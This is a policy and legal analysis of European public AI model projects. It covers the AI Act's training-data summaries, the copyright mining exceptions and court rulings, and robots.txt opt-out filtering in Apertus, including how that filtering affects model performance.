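The training summary is the duty that outsiders can check most easily. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades the summaries by a method that Blankvoort and colleagues developed. The method has 242 checks, such as whether the provider has given a contact address. An assessor scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0, and the scores are weighted by importance. Checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency grade, and checks on accessibility and ease of understanding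 count towards a usefulness grade.

A provider can lose points in this grading without breaking the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues score optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward providers who volunteer more information. They recorded no disagreement between assessors, but this is weak evidence that the scoring is reliable, because the second assessor checked the first one's work instead of grading separately.

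| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (2025) | Swiss AI | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Swiss AI | 54.2% (C) | 61.0% (C+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash, an open collaboration | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI, a company | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 3B | Hugging Face, a company | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

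Blankvoort and colleagues assessed five summaries. The first Apertus summary got the best grades, and they recommended it as an example to other providers. The Apertus team had filled in every field and marked the parts that didn't apply, but the summary lost a few points for irrelevant material in some fields. Blankvoort and colleagues then contacted four providers, and only the Apertus team replied. It accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account next time.

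The next summary scored much lower, almost entirely because of one answer. For version 1.5, the team said it had used crawlers to collect data but gave no further details. The score includes up to 46 follow-up checks on crawled data only if the provider answers yes to this question. AIAL gave that part of the summary 2.35% for transparency and zero for usefulness. The scores for the other parts barely changed.

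Apertus 1.5's fall to a C for transparency probably exaggerates the decline. Blankvoort and colleagues write that the overall score is the average of the scores for each part of the document. Apertus 1.5 would get about 83% by that method, slightly more than SmolLM3, which earned a B+. AIAL's published totals seem instead to pool all the weighted checks, which gives the long set of questions on crawling much more influence. But AIAL may have been generous on synthetic data, giving that part of the form full marks even though the Swiss team reported creating such data and gave no details there.

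The omission still matters because website owners can't tell from the summary whether Swiss AI's crawlers took their pages. The team may have ticked the box by mistake, since nearly all the sources it lists are public datasets compiled by others. Either way, it could correct the form in an afternoon. As it stands, the Apertus 1.5 summary probably doesn't meet the template's requirements on this point, although only the AI Office, and ultimately the courts, can settle whether it is "sufficiently detailed" for the Act.

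The rest of the form is detailed enough for a reader to find other problems. The Swiss National AI Institute says it placed the model on the EU market on 14 July 2026, but it last updated the form on 17 July. Providers are supposed to complete the form before release, though an earlier version may have existed. The training data run to April 2026, but the list of opted-out sites dates from January 2025, so the team may have missed owners who objected in between. The team also excludes datasets with share-alike licences, which require people to publish derived works on the same terms. Yet People's Speech, one of the speech collections it names, is partly under such a licence, and the team does not say it left that part out.

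A provider with less to disclose can get a good grade more easily. Bria says it trained its image model only on licensed data, and the template requires relatively little information about such data. Apertus 1.5 has a lower grade, but its developers name most of their large datasets, link to them and publish a full list. An author who suspects that a model was trained on their work can learn much more about Apertus's training data than about Bria's.

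In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from the large commercial developers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements. Microsoft had published a document resembling the template alongside Phi-4, but did not call it a public summary and left out whole sections. The Commission could not yet impose fines, and some of these companies may have published summaries since August. Even so, the Swiss team complied at a time when companies with far larger legal departments apparently did not.

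### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures published in July 2025. The Commission will mostly check whether signatories keep to the Code, and may reduce their fines if they do. Providers who don't sign have to show compliance in some other way, for example by comparing their own measures with those in the Code. They can also expect more requests for information. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral have signed, while xAI accepted only the part on safety and security.

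Swiss AI has not signed the EU's Code of Practice. It answered "No" to the question about signing in its training summary, but the same form links to what the team calls "our Code of Practice", which includes a summary of its copyright policy. The team appears to have used the EU's Code as a guide without making a formal commitment to the Commission.

Signing the Code would do less for a public project than for OpenAI. An open model below the systemic-risk threshold is exempt from the documentation duties and has no safety duties, and the training summary has its own template, so signing would add little beyond the Code's commitments on copyright. A team that already filters out opted-out sites may see no reason to sign, although a signature would make it harder for the team to quietly stop filtering.

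### The other public projects

Apertus is the only model from the main public projects known to have a published summary. Blankvoort and colleagues searched the web, developers' own pages and an index of open models, but found no summary for EuroLLM-22B, which had been released the month before and should have had one. No later summary has been found for EuroLLM, and none has been found for PLLuM, GaMS or OpenEuroLLM. There is also no evidence that these projects have signed the Code.

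Some of these models may not be late. PLLuM and GaMS are families of models, and any released before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply. Soofi is still in a closed beta and GPT-NL is in pilots. Their developers can argue that these trials are part of development, but the Commission considers a model placed on the market when the first copy is put on a customer's own machines, so even a pilot can trigger the duties.

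Open developers in general seem to pay the Act little attention. In September 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. Only 1,394 mentioned the Act, usually in a short statement that the owner complied or that users were responsible for complying. The figure is weak evidence of how many developers break the law, because most material on the site is not a general-purpose model and a developer can comply without mentioning the Act. One developer claimed to be outside the rules because a model had used fewer than 10^23 operations, treating the Commission's rough guide as law.

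OpenEuroLLM has the least excuse for omitting the official training-data summary form, and perhaps the easiest job of completing it. It released Prelude 9B well after the duties took effect. The training data it has already published tell outsiders far more than a summary would, but the Act still requires the form, which must also cover the text from the last phase of training. As the project's main funder, the Commission could ask for the missing form without opening an investigation.

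## Which copyright exception covers training by public research bodies?

Training a model on web text involves copying that text, first into a dataset and then onto the training machines. Most web text is in copyright, so European developers need either the owners' permission or a copyright exception. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, Articles 3 and 4. Universities and public research institutes appear to qualify for Article 3, the more generous one, yet some of them have chosen Article 4.

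### Articles 3 and 4 side by side

The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" used to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations, from digital text and data. The definition applies to both articles.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
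| Purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Material covered | Works the user can lawfully access | Works the user can lawfully access |
| Do opt-outs bind? | No | Yes |
| Keeping copies | For scientific research, including verifying results | Only as long as the mining requires |
| Sharing copies | No express right | No express right |

Lawful access covers freely available web pages as well as material an institution subscribes to. If an owner has validly opted out, a developer relying on Article 4 must get permission, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) confirms.

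### What the projects chose

Drabczyk and Tarkowski, who work for the Polish foundation Centrum Cyfrowe and the think tank Open Future, asked eight technical leads, principal investigators, and legal or data experts from seven initiatives which exception they use. Two of the initiatives don't need one. GPT-NL trains on public-domain and licensed text, and the French company Pleias uses only openly licensed text. The other five differ in which exception they use.

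| Initiative | Exception | Opt-outs | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | Article 3 | Tries to respect them | Assumes that training counts as research |
| GaMS | Article 3 | Not stated | Not stated |
| PLLuM | Article 4 | Must respect them | The model is also for commercial use |
| Soofi | Article 4, after starting with Article 3 | Must respect them | Unsure whether Article 3 allows a commercially usable release |
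| Climate publications repository | Could use Article 3 | Respects them | Reputation, and fear of losing the exception |

Drabczyk and Tarkowski conclude that all but one of the projects relying on the exceptions have opted for Article 4. Their own descriptions of the projects don't quite support this, because only PLLuM and Soofi clearly use Article 4 as their legal basis. The count is correct if it includes every project that respects opt-outs, since OpenEuroLLM and the climate repository do so though their teams don't think they have to. The legal basis still matters, because a team that respects opt-outs voluntarily can keep its data under Article 3 and stop filtering whenever it likes.

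It is unclear whether OpenEuroLLM follows Article 3 or Article 4. The study reports that the consortium assumes Article 3 applies. However, an unnamed interviewee said that their project follows Article 4 because its funder, Digital Europe, requires commercially usable results, and OpenEuroLLM is the only project that the study describes as having Digital Europe funding. Perhaps two people from the same consortium gave different answers.

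COMMUNIA's *New study* states that COMMUNIA, which campaigns for broader copyright exceptions, commissioned the study. Drabczyk and Tarkowski openly aim to give policymakers arguments for defending the research exception, and they interviewed no publishers or authors. Their eight interviews are still useful evidence of what developers believe and why they are cautious. They are much weaker evidence of what the law allows, and there are too few of them to show how common any view is.

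### Does commercial use change the purpose?

The developers argue for Article 4 because Article 3 depends on the purpose of the copying as well as on who does it. One interviewee said that being a scientific institution was not enough, "because purpose matters". PLLuM's developers are all research institutions, but the Polish ministry wanted a model for civil servants and businesses too. A permissive licence lets any company build a product on the model, so on this view a team that plans such a release is copying text partly to make a commercial tool, which the research exception doesn't cover. According to COMMUNIA, university legal teams frequently advise against Article 3 for this reason.

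The directive gives this argument only limited support. Article 3 requires a research purpose, but the research may be commercial. The directive defines a research organisation as a university, institute or similar body that works on a not-for-profit basis, reinvests its profits in research or has a public-interest mission. It excludes a body if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. An open release gives nobody preferential access, because every competitor can download the same weights. The directive's preamble also lets research organisations use the exception in partnerships with private companies.

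It is less clear whether building a model for general use counts as scientific research. OpenEuroLLM can make a good case for Prelude 9B, because it is a base model meant mainly for researchers and much of its training data is published. A ministry that commissions a language model for its civil servants is doing something closer to buying software, even if universities build the model. Soofi has a further difficulty because Article 3 covers only research organisations and heritage institutions, and an industry association leads its consortium. PLLuM and Soofi therefore had reasons beyond the licence to be cautious.

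### The LAION rulings in Hamburg

The most relevant court decisions concern LAION, a German non-profit association that publishes a free dataset of links to web images, with descriptions, for training image models. While building the dataset, LAION downloaded a photograph from a picture agency's website to check that the image matched its description. The photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION.

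The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under Germany's version of Article 3. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the court was inclined to find that the general exception didn't apply, because it thought the agency's opt-out was probably valid.

The city's higher court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and accepted both exceptions. In its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), the court described building the dataset as applied research, meaning methodical, verifiable work aimed at producing knowledge later. It did not matter that companies could also use the dataset, since no private company had decisive influence over LAION. According to *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), it also did not matter that LAION pursued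 no independent research.

This comes close to directly rejecting the argument about commercial use. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* adds that the court also regarded later AI training on the dataset as applied research, which would help model developers. But LAION was defending a download made to build a dataset, and had not trained a model on the photograph. The case is pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and courts in Poland or Slovenia don't have to follow a German ruling.

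The two Hamburg courts disagreed about the opt-out. The agency's website had banned automated programs from scraping it, but the ban was written in ordinary prose. According to Hogan Lovells, the higher court held that the ban was not machine-readable because software in 2021 could not have understood it. A court could decide differently about text collected in 2026, when language models can easily read a website's terms. The form of the opt-out would not matter under the research exception, because owners have no right to opt out of that exception.

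### Does training count as mining?

A Munich court has raised a more basic objection in a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against OpenAI over its language models. The editors of Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), summarise the court's reasoning in their own headnotes. They write that Germany's version of Article 4 covers the copies developers make while compiling training data, but not copies made during training itself, because these do more than prepare for text and data mining.

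OpenAI is a company, but a university could face the same objection because Articles 3 and 4 share a definition of mining. If training falls outside that definition, neither exception covers it. The case has gone to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The EU Court of Justice could settle this question in *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, Like Company argues that training falls outside the exception because it causes economic harm and did not serve legitimate scientific research. The second argument looks weak under Article 4, which doesn't require a research purpose.

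Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* records that a Budapest court referred four questions to the EU court in April 2025 and the EU court held a hearing in March 2026. On 3 November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the court, gave an opinion that does not bind the judges.

Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the two questions on training. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports that he found no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He also thought that training was not the kind of "online use" that the press publishers' right covers. For completeness, he added that the mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on copyrighted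 works, though he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

The judges are still deliberating, and they may well follow his advice and not rule on training. Even a ruling on training would concern Article 4, so it would not decide whether an open model with a commercial licence counts as research. But if the judges agree that training is mining, public projects that respect opt-outs, such as PLLuM and Soofi, will have a secure legal basis for training however the courts interpret "scientific research". GaMS would still depend on that interpretation for any opted-out text in its data.

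### Keeping and sharing the data

The choice of exception also affects what a team can do with its data after training. One interviewee told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that Article 4 allows no data retention after a project ends, no sharing and no verification. The directive is a little less strict on retention, because it lets developers keep copies for as long as the mining requires. A team that regularly trains new versions could argue that it still needs them. A team that deletes its data can't use it to investigate a later complaint or to prove that it removed a particular website.

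Article 3 lets researchers keep copies to verify their results, but it does not clearly let them give those copies to outsiders. This makes OpenEuroLLM's duty to publish its training data legally awkward.

HPLT's 50-terabyte collection of cleaned web text cost €6 million, nearly a quarter of the maximum that the Commission offered in the call OpenEuroLLM won. Drabczyk and Tarkowski conclude that doubt about whether the text can be shared wastes resources, because researchers each have to work with crawl data on their own.

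That conclusion is probably too strong. The same study lists HPLT among the datasets that developers typically use, and OpenEuroLLM trains on it, so the text is circulating. Whoever hosts the files still takes a legal risk, and more cautious institutions may repeat the cleaning or do without the data, but these effects are harder to measure.

Some national laws allow limited sharing. Germany, for example, lets researchers share copies with a defined group for joint research and with individual people who are checking its quality. This covers a consortium or a reviewer, but not a public download. Another option is to publish links or scripts instead of text, as LAION did with its images, so that users make their own copies. But web pages change and disappear, so a rebuilt dataset may not match the original.

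### Switzerland, the United States and Japan

The Apertus team trained its model in Switzerland, where Article 24d of the Copyright Act allows copying for scientific research if a technical process requires the copies and the researcher has lawful access. The provision gives rightsholders no opt-out, and anyone doing research, including a company, can use it. Swiss law therefore probably did not require the team's opt-out filtering. However, the provision doesn't mention AI, and it is debatable in Switzerland too whether building a general-purpose model counts as research.

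The United States has no specific exception for text and data mining, so developers rely on fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case. Yamada (2026), in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, describes two California rulings from June 2025 that found training on books to be fair use. One held that Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, and the other was limited to the evidence in that case. A Delaware court rejected the defence for a legal research tool trained on another company's case summaries, and an appeals court upheld the decision. Under fair use, an American university would have no opt-outs to check, but it would be less certain in advance that its training was lawful.

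Japan is more permissive. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows information analysis, including AI training, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed in the work. The use must stay within what is necessary and must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The article does not distinguish between researchers and companies, so the dispute over commercial release would hardly arise.

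### Proposals for reform

Drabczyk and Tarkowski want EU law to confirm that training is text and data mining under both articles. They believe research bodies can already publish model weights under open licences without losing the Article 3 exception, and they want the law to confirm this too. Their proposals would also give researchers a right to share training datasets for peer review and evaluation, and protect those who followed standard procedures in good faith from copyright claims. They also propose a European public training corpus, with the Slovenian library agreement as a model.

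Their interviewees would go further and make the exception depend on how developers release a model rather than on who trains it. This would protect PLLuM, but it might also protect Meta when it releases a model's weights, depending on the definition of open source. Limiting the exception to publicly funded work, as some of the interviewees' comments suggest, would avoid that result.

Other groups have made similar requests. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) asks for a research exception with no commercial restriction and a right to publish the datasets that researchers mine. COMMUNIA's *Our response to the Commission’s call for evidence* (2026) calls for a general research exception that works across borders.

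Rights holders can rely on the three-step test, an international rule that limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that normal exploitation includes emerging and potential licensing markets. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Kneschke vs. LAION* criticises the first Hamburg ruling for ignoring owners' ability to license their works as training material.

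GPT-NL, PLLuM and Soofi, all public projects, have signed licences with publishers or other owners, which supports this argument. A wider Article 3 would give such projects less reason to pay. It would also let a company benefit from text that the owner had barred it from using, by downloading a model that a university had trained on that text. Szpunar concluded that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading of the mining exception, but he was considering Article 4, which lets owners opt out. His conclusion might not hold for a broad research exception without an opt-out.

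An opt-out doesn't guarantee payment either. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 market assumptions in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them unsourced. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found to be true. If they can't, blocking a crawler may keep their text out of a model without earning them anything.

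Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes a levy as a compromise. Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay a share of that revenue into a fund, mostly for creators and rights holders. A university would owe nothing for releasing an open model, but a company that sold access to the same model would pay. In exchange for the levy, rights holders could no longer opt publicly available text out of training, so public projects would no longer need to filter for opt-outs. Rights holders could still put their work behind a paywall, but they would lose their current option of keeping it free to read and out of AI training.

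The European Commission is considering changes to the law. Its call for evidence opened in May 2026 and drew 442 responses, which MLex described as "stubbornly divided". A more detailed consultation followed from 29 September to 3 November, and one of its four topics was copyright and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The Commission has told Parliament that it is reviewing the mining exceptions and will explore new measures to help rights holders license their work.

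The Hellenic Copyright Organization expects any legislative proposal in 2027 (*European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform of European*, 2026). It would probably be a directive, so Parliament and the member states would have to agree on it, and each country would then have to write it into its own law. Research teams will probably have to choose between the existing Articles 3 and 4 for several more years.

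## How is robots.txt applied to past web crawls, and what does it cost?

A team that respects opt-outs has to decide which date's robots.txt rules to follow. Public projects mostly train on archives that go back ten years or more, and few website owners were thinking about language models in 2015. Many have since added rules against AI crawlers to their robots.txt files, but those rules don't remove the copies already in Common Crawl's archives. The Apertus team applied the new rules to the old copies.

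### The Apertus procedure

Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe a filter with five steps:

1. Rank web domains by how much text they contribute to FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages).
2. Take the top million English domains and the top million non-English ones.
3. Fetch each domain's robots.txt file as of January 2025.
4. Check the file for rules against 11 named AI crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, or against all crawlers at once.
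5. Delete the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

The team had fewer than two million robots.txt files to check, because some domains were on both lists and others had gone offline. It treated a missing file as permission, so the pages of a newspaper that closed in 2019 would stay in the training data.

Suppose that a newspaper still in business has this robots.txt file:

```
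User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search/
```

The first rule blocks OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, from the whole site. The asterisk covers every other crawler, which may fetch anything except the search pages. Common Crawl can therefore still collect the newspaper's articles, and a developer who relies on Common Crawl to follow robots.txt can train on them. The Apertus filter removes all of these articles, back to 2013, because it applies when a site blocks even one of the crawlers on its list.

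It is less clear what happens if a site blocks GPTBot from a single folder. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write in the main text of their report that they removed blocked content, but in an appendix they write that they removed the content of any website that blocked a listed crawler.

The retroactive filter reduced FineWeb-Edu, an English dataset of educational pages, from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens (about 8%), and FineWeb-2 from 47 to 45 trillion (about 4%). These losses exclude pages that Common Crawl had already skipped because their owners were blocking it at the time of the crawl.

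The team also counted the removed documents by which crawler their sites had blocked. These counts cover far less text than the filter removed, so they apparently come from a sample. Sites that blocked GPTBot supplied 82% of the removed English documents, and sites that blocked Common Crawl's crawler supplied 64%. About a third of the removed documents thus seem to come from sites that still allow Common Crawl.

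Treating a block on one company as a refusal to everyone is a broad reading of robots.txt. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million websites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German national domains. Among the sites that blocked AI crawlers by name, between 20% and 42%, depending on the country, named only one operator's crawlers. Some of those owners may object to OpenAI but not to a Swiss university. But a project that trains on other people's archives has no crawler for owners to name, so it has to infer their wishes from rules written for other crawlers.

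The filter also counts a block on all crawlers as an AI opt-out. Lawenda does not, because such a rule says nothing about AI.

### Does the model get worse?

The check takes little computation, since robots.txt files are small and the filter works on whole domains. The bigger concern is that removing data could weaken the model. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) call this loss the data compliance gap, meaning the difference in test scores between a model trained on all the data and one trained without the opted-out data. Three of them lead the Apertus project, so they had a stake in finding a small gap.

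The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. One model used all of FineWeb-Edu, and another used the filtered version. A third used the filtered version without the sites of 1,158 news publishers, to test the effect of the whole news industry opting out. This removed about another 4% of the tokens.

| Score | All data | Opt-outs removed | Opt-outs and news removed |
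|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests, as published | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Winogrande | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average of the other nine | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

On the published averages, the filtered model is slightly better. That advantage depends on one test, Winogrande, which asks which of two things a pronoun refers to. The filtered model scored 5.3 points higher on it, and there is no obvious reason why losing news and medical pages should help anyone with pronouns. Without Winogrande, the filtered model is 0.3 points worse instead of 0.3 points better, and the model with the least data ties with the one that had everything. (The published 42.6 also looks like a slip, since that model's ten scores average about 42.8.)

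Differences this small are probably noise. Fan and colleagues report only one training run per dataset, which gives no measure of how much scores vary by chance. Some tests were also too hard to be informative. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question, the models scored between 20% and 21%, about what they would get by guessing.

The experiment indicates that a large loss of general ability is unlikely at this scale. It can't show much about the effect of having less text, because neither model was short of data: 100 billion tokens is only about 2% of the 4.5 trillion left after filtering. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens and came much closer to using up its supply, so losing 8% of the text could matter more there.

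Fan and colleagues did find losses on a separate test of facts. The filtered model was noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and at rejecting statements altered to mislead it. They suspect that the blocked science and medical sites contain many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model reject false statements.

A second experiment tested individual subject areas. A model already trained on 1.6 trillion filtered tokens was trained on 100 billion more, with or without the main blocked sites in one subject. Restoring medical sites such as WebMD and Healthline raised the score on PubMedQA, a test about biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and a score for health and science facts from 44.5 to 46.9. Restoring news sites, or maths and science sites, had no consistent effect on the matching tests.

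The medical result is plausible but uncertain. The restored medical sites hold about 10 billion tokens, which Fan and colleagues say they added in natural proportion. The sites would therefore make up about 0.2% of the final-stage text, which is very little to produce a two-point gain. Restoring the maths and science sites also raised the score for health and science facts by 1.1 points, so part of the medical gain may be chance. In a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens, restoring the medical sites slightly lowered the PubMedQA score.

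Larger models memorise more of their training data, so the gap could be wider for them. Fan and colleagues also say that their models were too small to test mathematical reasoning. There seems to be no published replication at a larger scale. The Apertus models can't be used to measure the gap either, because nobody has trained an otherwise identical 70-billion-parameter model on the unfiltered data, which would cost about as much as training the original.

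Some developers working in smaller languages told Drabczyk and Tarkowski they fear that opt-outs are shrinking the open web, and that languages such as Slovenian, Polish and Dutch will suffer most. The Apertus figures are somewhat reassuring because the multilingual loss was half the English loss and fell mainly on widely spoken European languages. But small languages have less text to lose, and the multilingual average is a poor guide to the loss in any one of them.

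### Copies on other sites

A robots.txt file covers only one site, but articles get copied to others. To see how much copied text survived the filter, Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared 50 consecutive word units with pages from three blocked sites.

| Blocked site | Matching documents before filtering | Matching documents after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
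| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

The share of documents that match the New York Times fell by only a quarter. Fan and colleagues inspected the remaining matches and found that many came from other sites that had republished the newspaper's articles. One such article, about Google's quantum computing laboratory, stayed in the data because it was on a personal blog whose owner had not blocked any crawlers.

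The figures for the other two sites probably exaggerate the problem. Medical Xpress republishes material such as university press releases, so a match may be another legitimate copy of the same release. Stack Exchange posts matched pages that quoted the same source, in one case Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

Republication may also partly explain why removing 1,158 news publishers hardly changed the test scores. The filter removes less of the publishers' text than they would expect, and the model can still learn about the same events from copies and from other sites. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) makes the more general point that a rights holder can't opt out every copy of a work on the internet. What a model can recite from the remaining copies depends on how its developers train it.

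A block can also remove text that its authors were happy to share. The restored medical sites included BioMed Central, which publishes open-access research. Its articles are free to reuse under their licences, but the filter removed them because of the site's robots.txt file.

### Opt-outs that the filter misses

The check doesn't cover sites outside the two rankings. Even if the Swiss team's lists had contained only sites from Lawenda's five countries, they would have left out at least 1.4 million of the 3.4 million sites.

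The effect on the training data is probably much smaller than that number suggests, because large sites opt out far more often. Lawenda cites an earlier audit by Longpre and colleagues, who found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but only 3.4% of a random sample. In Lawenda's own data, about 1.3% of all sites opted out, and popular sites did so 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Ranking domains by how much text they contribute is therefore a sensible way to find most of the opted-out text with a limited number of checks.

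**Terms of use.** Some owners refuse AI training only in their terms of use, which the filter does not check. Lawenda checked the terms pages of a sample of sites and estimates that counting such refusals would raise the number of opting-out sites in Germany by about 5%, or 12% at most. Such refusals were also rare in the other countries. These figures count sites rather than text, and one large publisher can have more text than thousands of small businesses.

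One developer told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that filtering for opt-outs written in the terms would use a significant part of the project's computing budget. Other teams check such statements by hand. Courts have not settled whether such wording is a valid opt-out, so a team might spend money on checks that the law doesn't require.

The filter looks for rules that block crawlers, but site owners can now state a preference about AI training without blocking any. In 2025 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, which let owners add the line "Content-Signal: ai-train=no" to robots.txt. By October 2026 these signals made up 81% of the opt-outs that Lawenda found on Czech sites and 75% on Slovak ones. A filter that searches only for blocked crawlers would miss nearly all of these signals.

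Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-out signals come from the online shop platform Shoptet. In August or September 2026, it began adding the opt-out line to its customers' robots.txt files unless they chose otherwise. Without Shoptet's template, the share of Czech sites that opt out would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%. Many shopkeepers may not know they have opted out, and it is legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's decision. A cautious developer would probably respect the opt-out anyway, since product descriptions add little to the training data.

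A list of opt-outs from January 2025 can't include sites that objected later. Fan and colleagues traced the rules of the 20 sites that lost the most documents. Some already blocked ByteDance's crawler in 2021. OpenAI's crawler appeared on their blocklists from mid-2023, and those of several other large companies followed by mid-2024. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has also asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. It enforces that choice within its own network, and the choice doesn't appear in robots.txt, so even a fresh copy of every robots.txt file would miss some opt-outs.

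### What Apertus 1.5 did

Apertus 1.5 reused the January 2025 list of blocked sites, so its data would still include a newspaper that blocked only GPTBot in the summer of 2025. The same rule a year earlier would have removed the newspaper entirely. Common Crawl would have skipped only sites that blocked its own crawler. The team could have caught sites that blocked only other crawlers by fetching the robots.txt files again, which would have cost very little compared with training a 70-billion-parameter model.

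The filter is also weaker for the images that the new version added. The Swiss National AI Institute reports filtering two image datasets by robots.txt, MINT-1T and PixMo-Cap, but the team removed images only from sites on the existing list. That list ranks sites by how much text they supply, so a photographer's portfolio with little text would probably not be on it. The institute's descriptions of the other large image datasets don't mention robots.txt.

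The institute's descriptions of its audio data don't mention filtering for opt-outs either, although one of the speech collections draws on podcasts and YouTube. The institute does say in general terms that it filtered its large pretraining datasets for opt-outs, so the individual descriptions may just be incomplete. Outsiders should eventually be able to check this in the published data.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues went further than the web filter required when selecting text for post-training. They excluded whole datasets if the original provider had opted out of AI training through robots.txt, even when someone else had repackaged the data under an open licence.

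### OpenEuroLLM and Soofi

OpenEuroLLM has done something similar on a smaller scale. Its HPLT dataset includes crawls from before the EU's text and data mining exception. According to Drabczyk and Tarkowski, the consortium went back through those crawls and removed domains whose robots.txt files denied access. For the rest of its data, it assumes that the dataset builders cleaned it properly.

That assumption matters more because OpenEuroLLM uses machine translations of text from one of those datasets, Nemotron-CC, to add 100 billion words for each of its less-resourced languages. If the owner of an English page opted out after Common Crawl collected it, translations of that page may now exist in a couple of dozen languages. Removing them would be difficult unless the consortium recorded the source of each translation.

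Soofi does no crawling and doesn't use raw Common Crawl archives. It works closely with the chip company Nvidia and trains on Nvidia's Nemotron datasets, among others. It has invested in copyright checks, including some of individual sources, but for web text it depends on the people who prepared the datasets. This is a weak point for a project that relies on the copyright exception that lets rightsholders opt out, because Soofi would be responsible for their mistakes. Drabczyk and Tarkowski do not report whether anyone applied recent robots.txt files to the older pages.

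The Apertus and OpenEuroLLM teams have shown that developers can apply current opt-out rules to old pages, but no one can recover the wishes of an owner whose site has disappeared. One interviewed developer regarded retroactive filtering as impossible for any page that predates the rules.

### What private developers do

Private developers generally promise to respect robots.txt when they crawl. Apple makes this promise for its own crawler, Applebot, according to Fan and colleagues. According to the European Commission, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to using crawlers that respect robots.txt and to complying with other opt-out protocols once standards bodies or an EU process has approved them.

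The promise about crawlers does not obviously require a company to delete pages it fetched before the owner objected. A site that blocks GPTBot today stops OpenAI from crawling it again, but OpenAI may still have the articles it collected in 2022. No large commercial developer is known to have made a public commitment like the Swiss one. Some may filter old data without saying so, but outsiders can't tell because these developers don't publish their training data.

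Crawlers do not always obey robots.txt at the time of crawling either. *Yes, But Not Always* cites measurements by Kim and colleagues, who found that crawlers comply less often as the rules become stricter, and that many rarely check the file. Some malicious bots pretend to be crawlers with better access. These findings cover web crawlers in general, not just those of the companies that signed the Code. Public projects that use Common Crawl at least start from an archive whose operator follows robots.txt.

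### Attempts to agree on a standard

Much of this guesswork would disappear if owners had one recognised way to refuse AI training, but at present they have too many. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* lists the TDM Reservation Protocol and TDM·AI, both designed for the EU's copyright opt-out, as well as C2PA and IPTC PLUS, broader systems that also offer an opt-out. Few owners use the purpose-built TDM Reservation Protocol. Lawenda found opt-outs in its files on between 1 and 173 domains per country, while more than 93% of opt-outs in every country used robots.txt rules or Content Signals.

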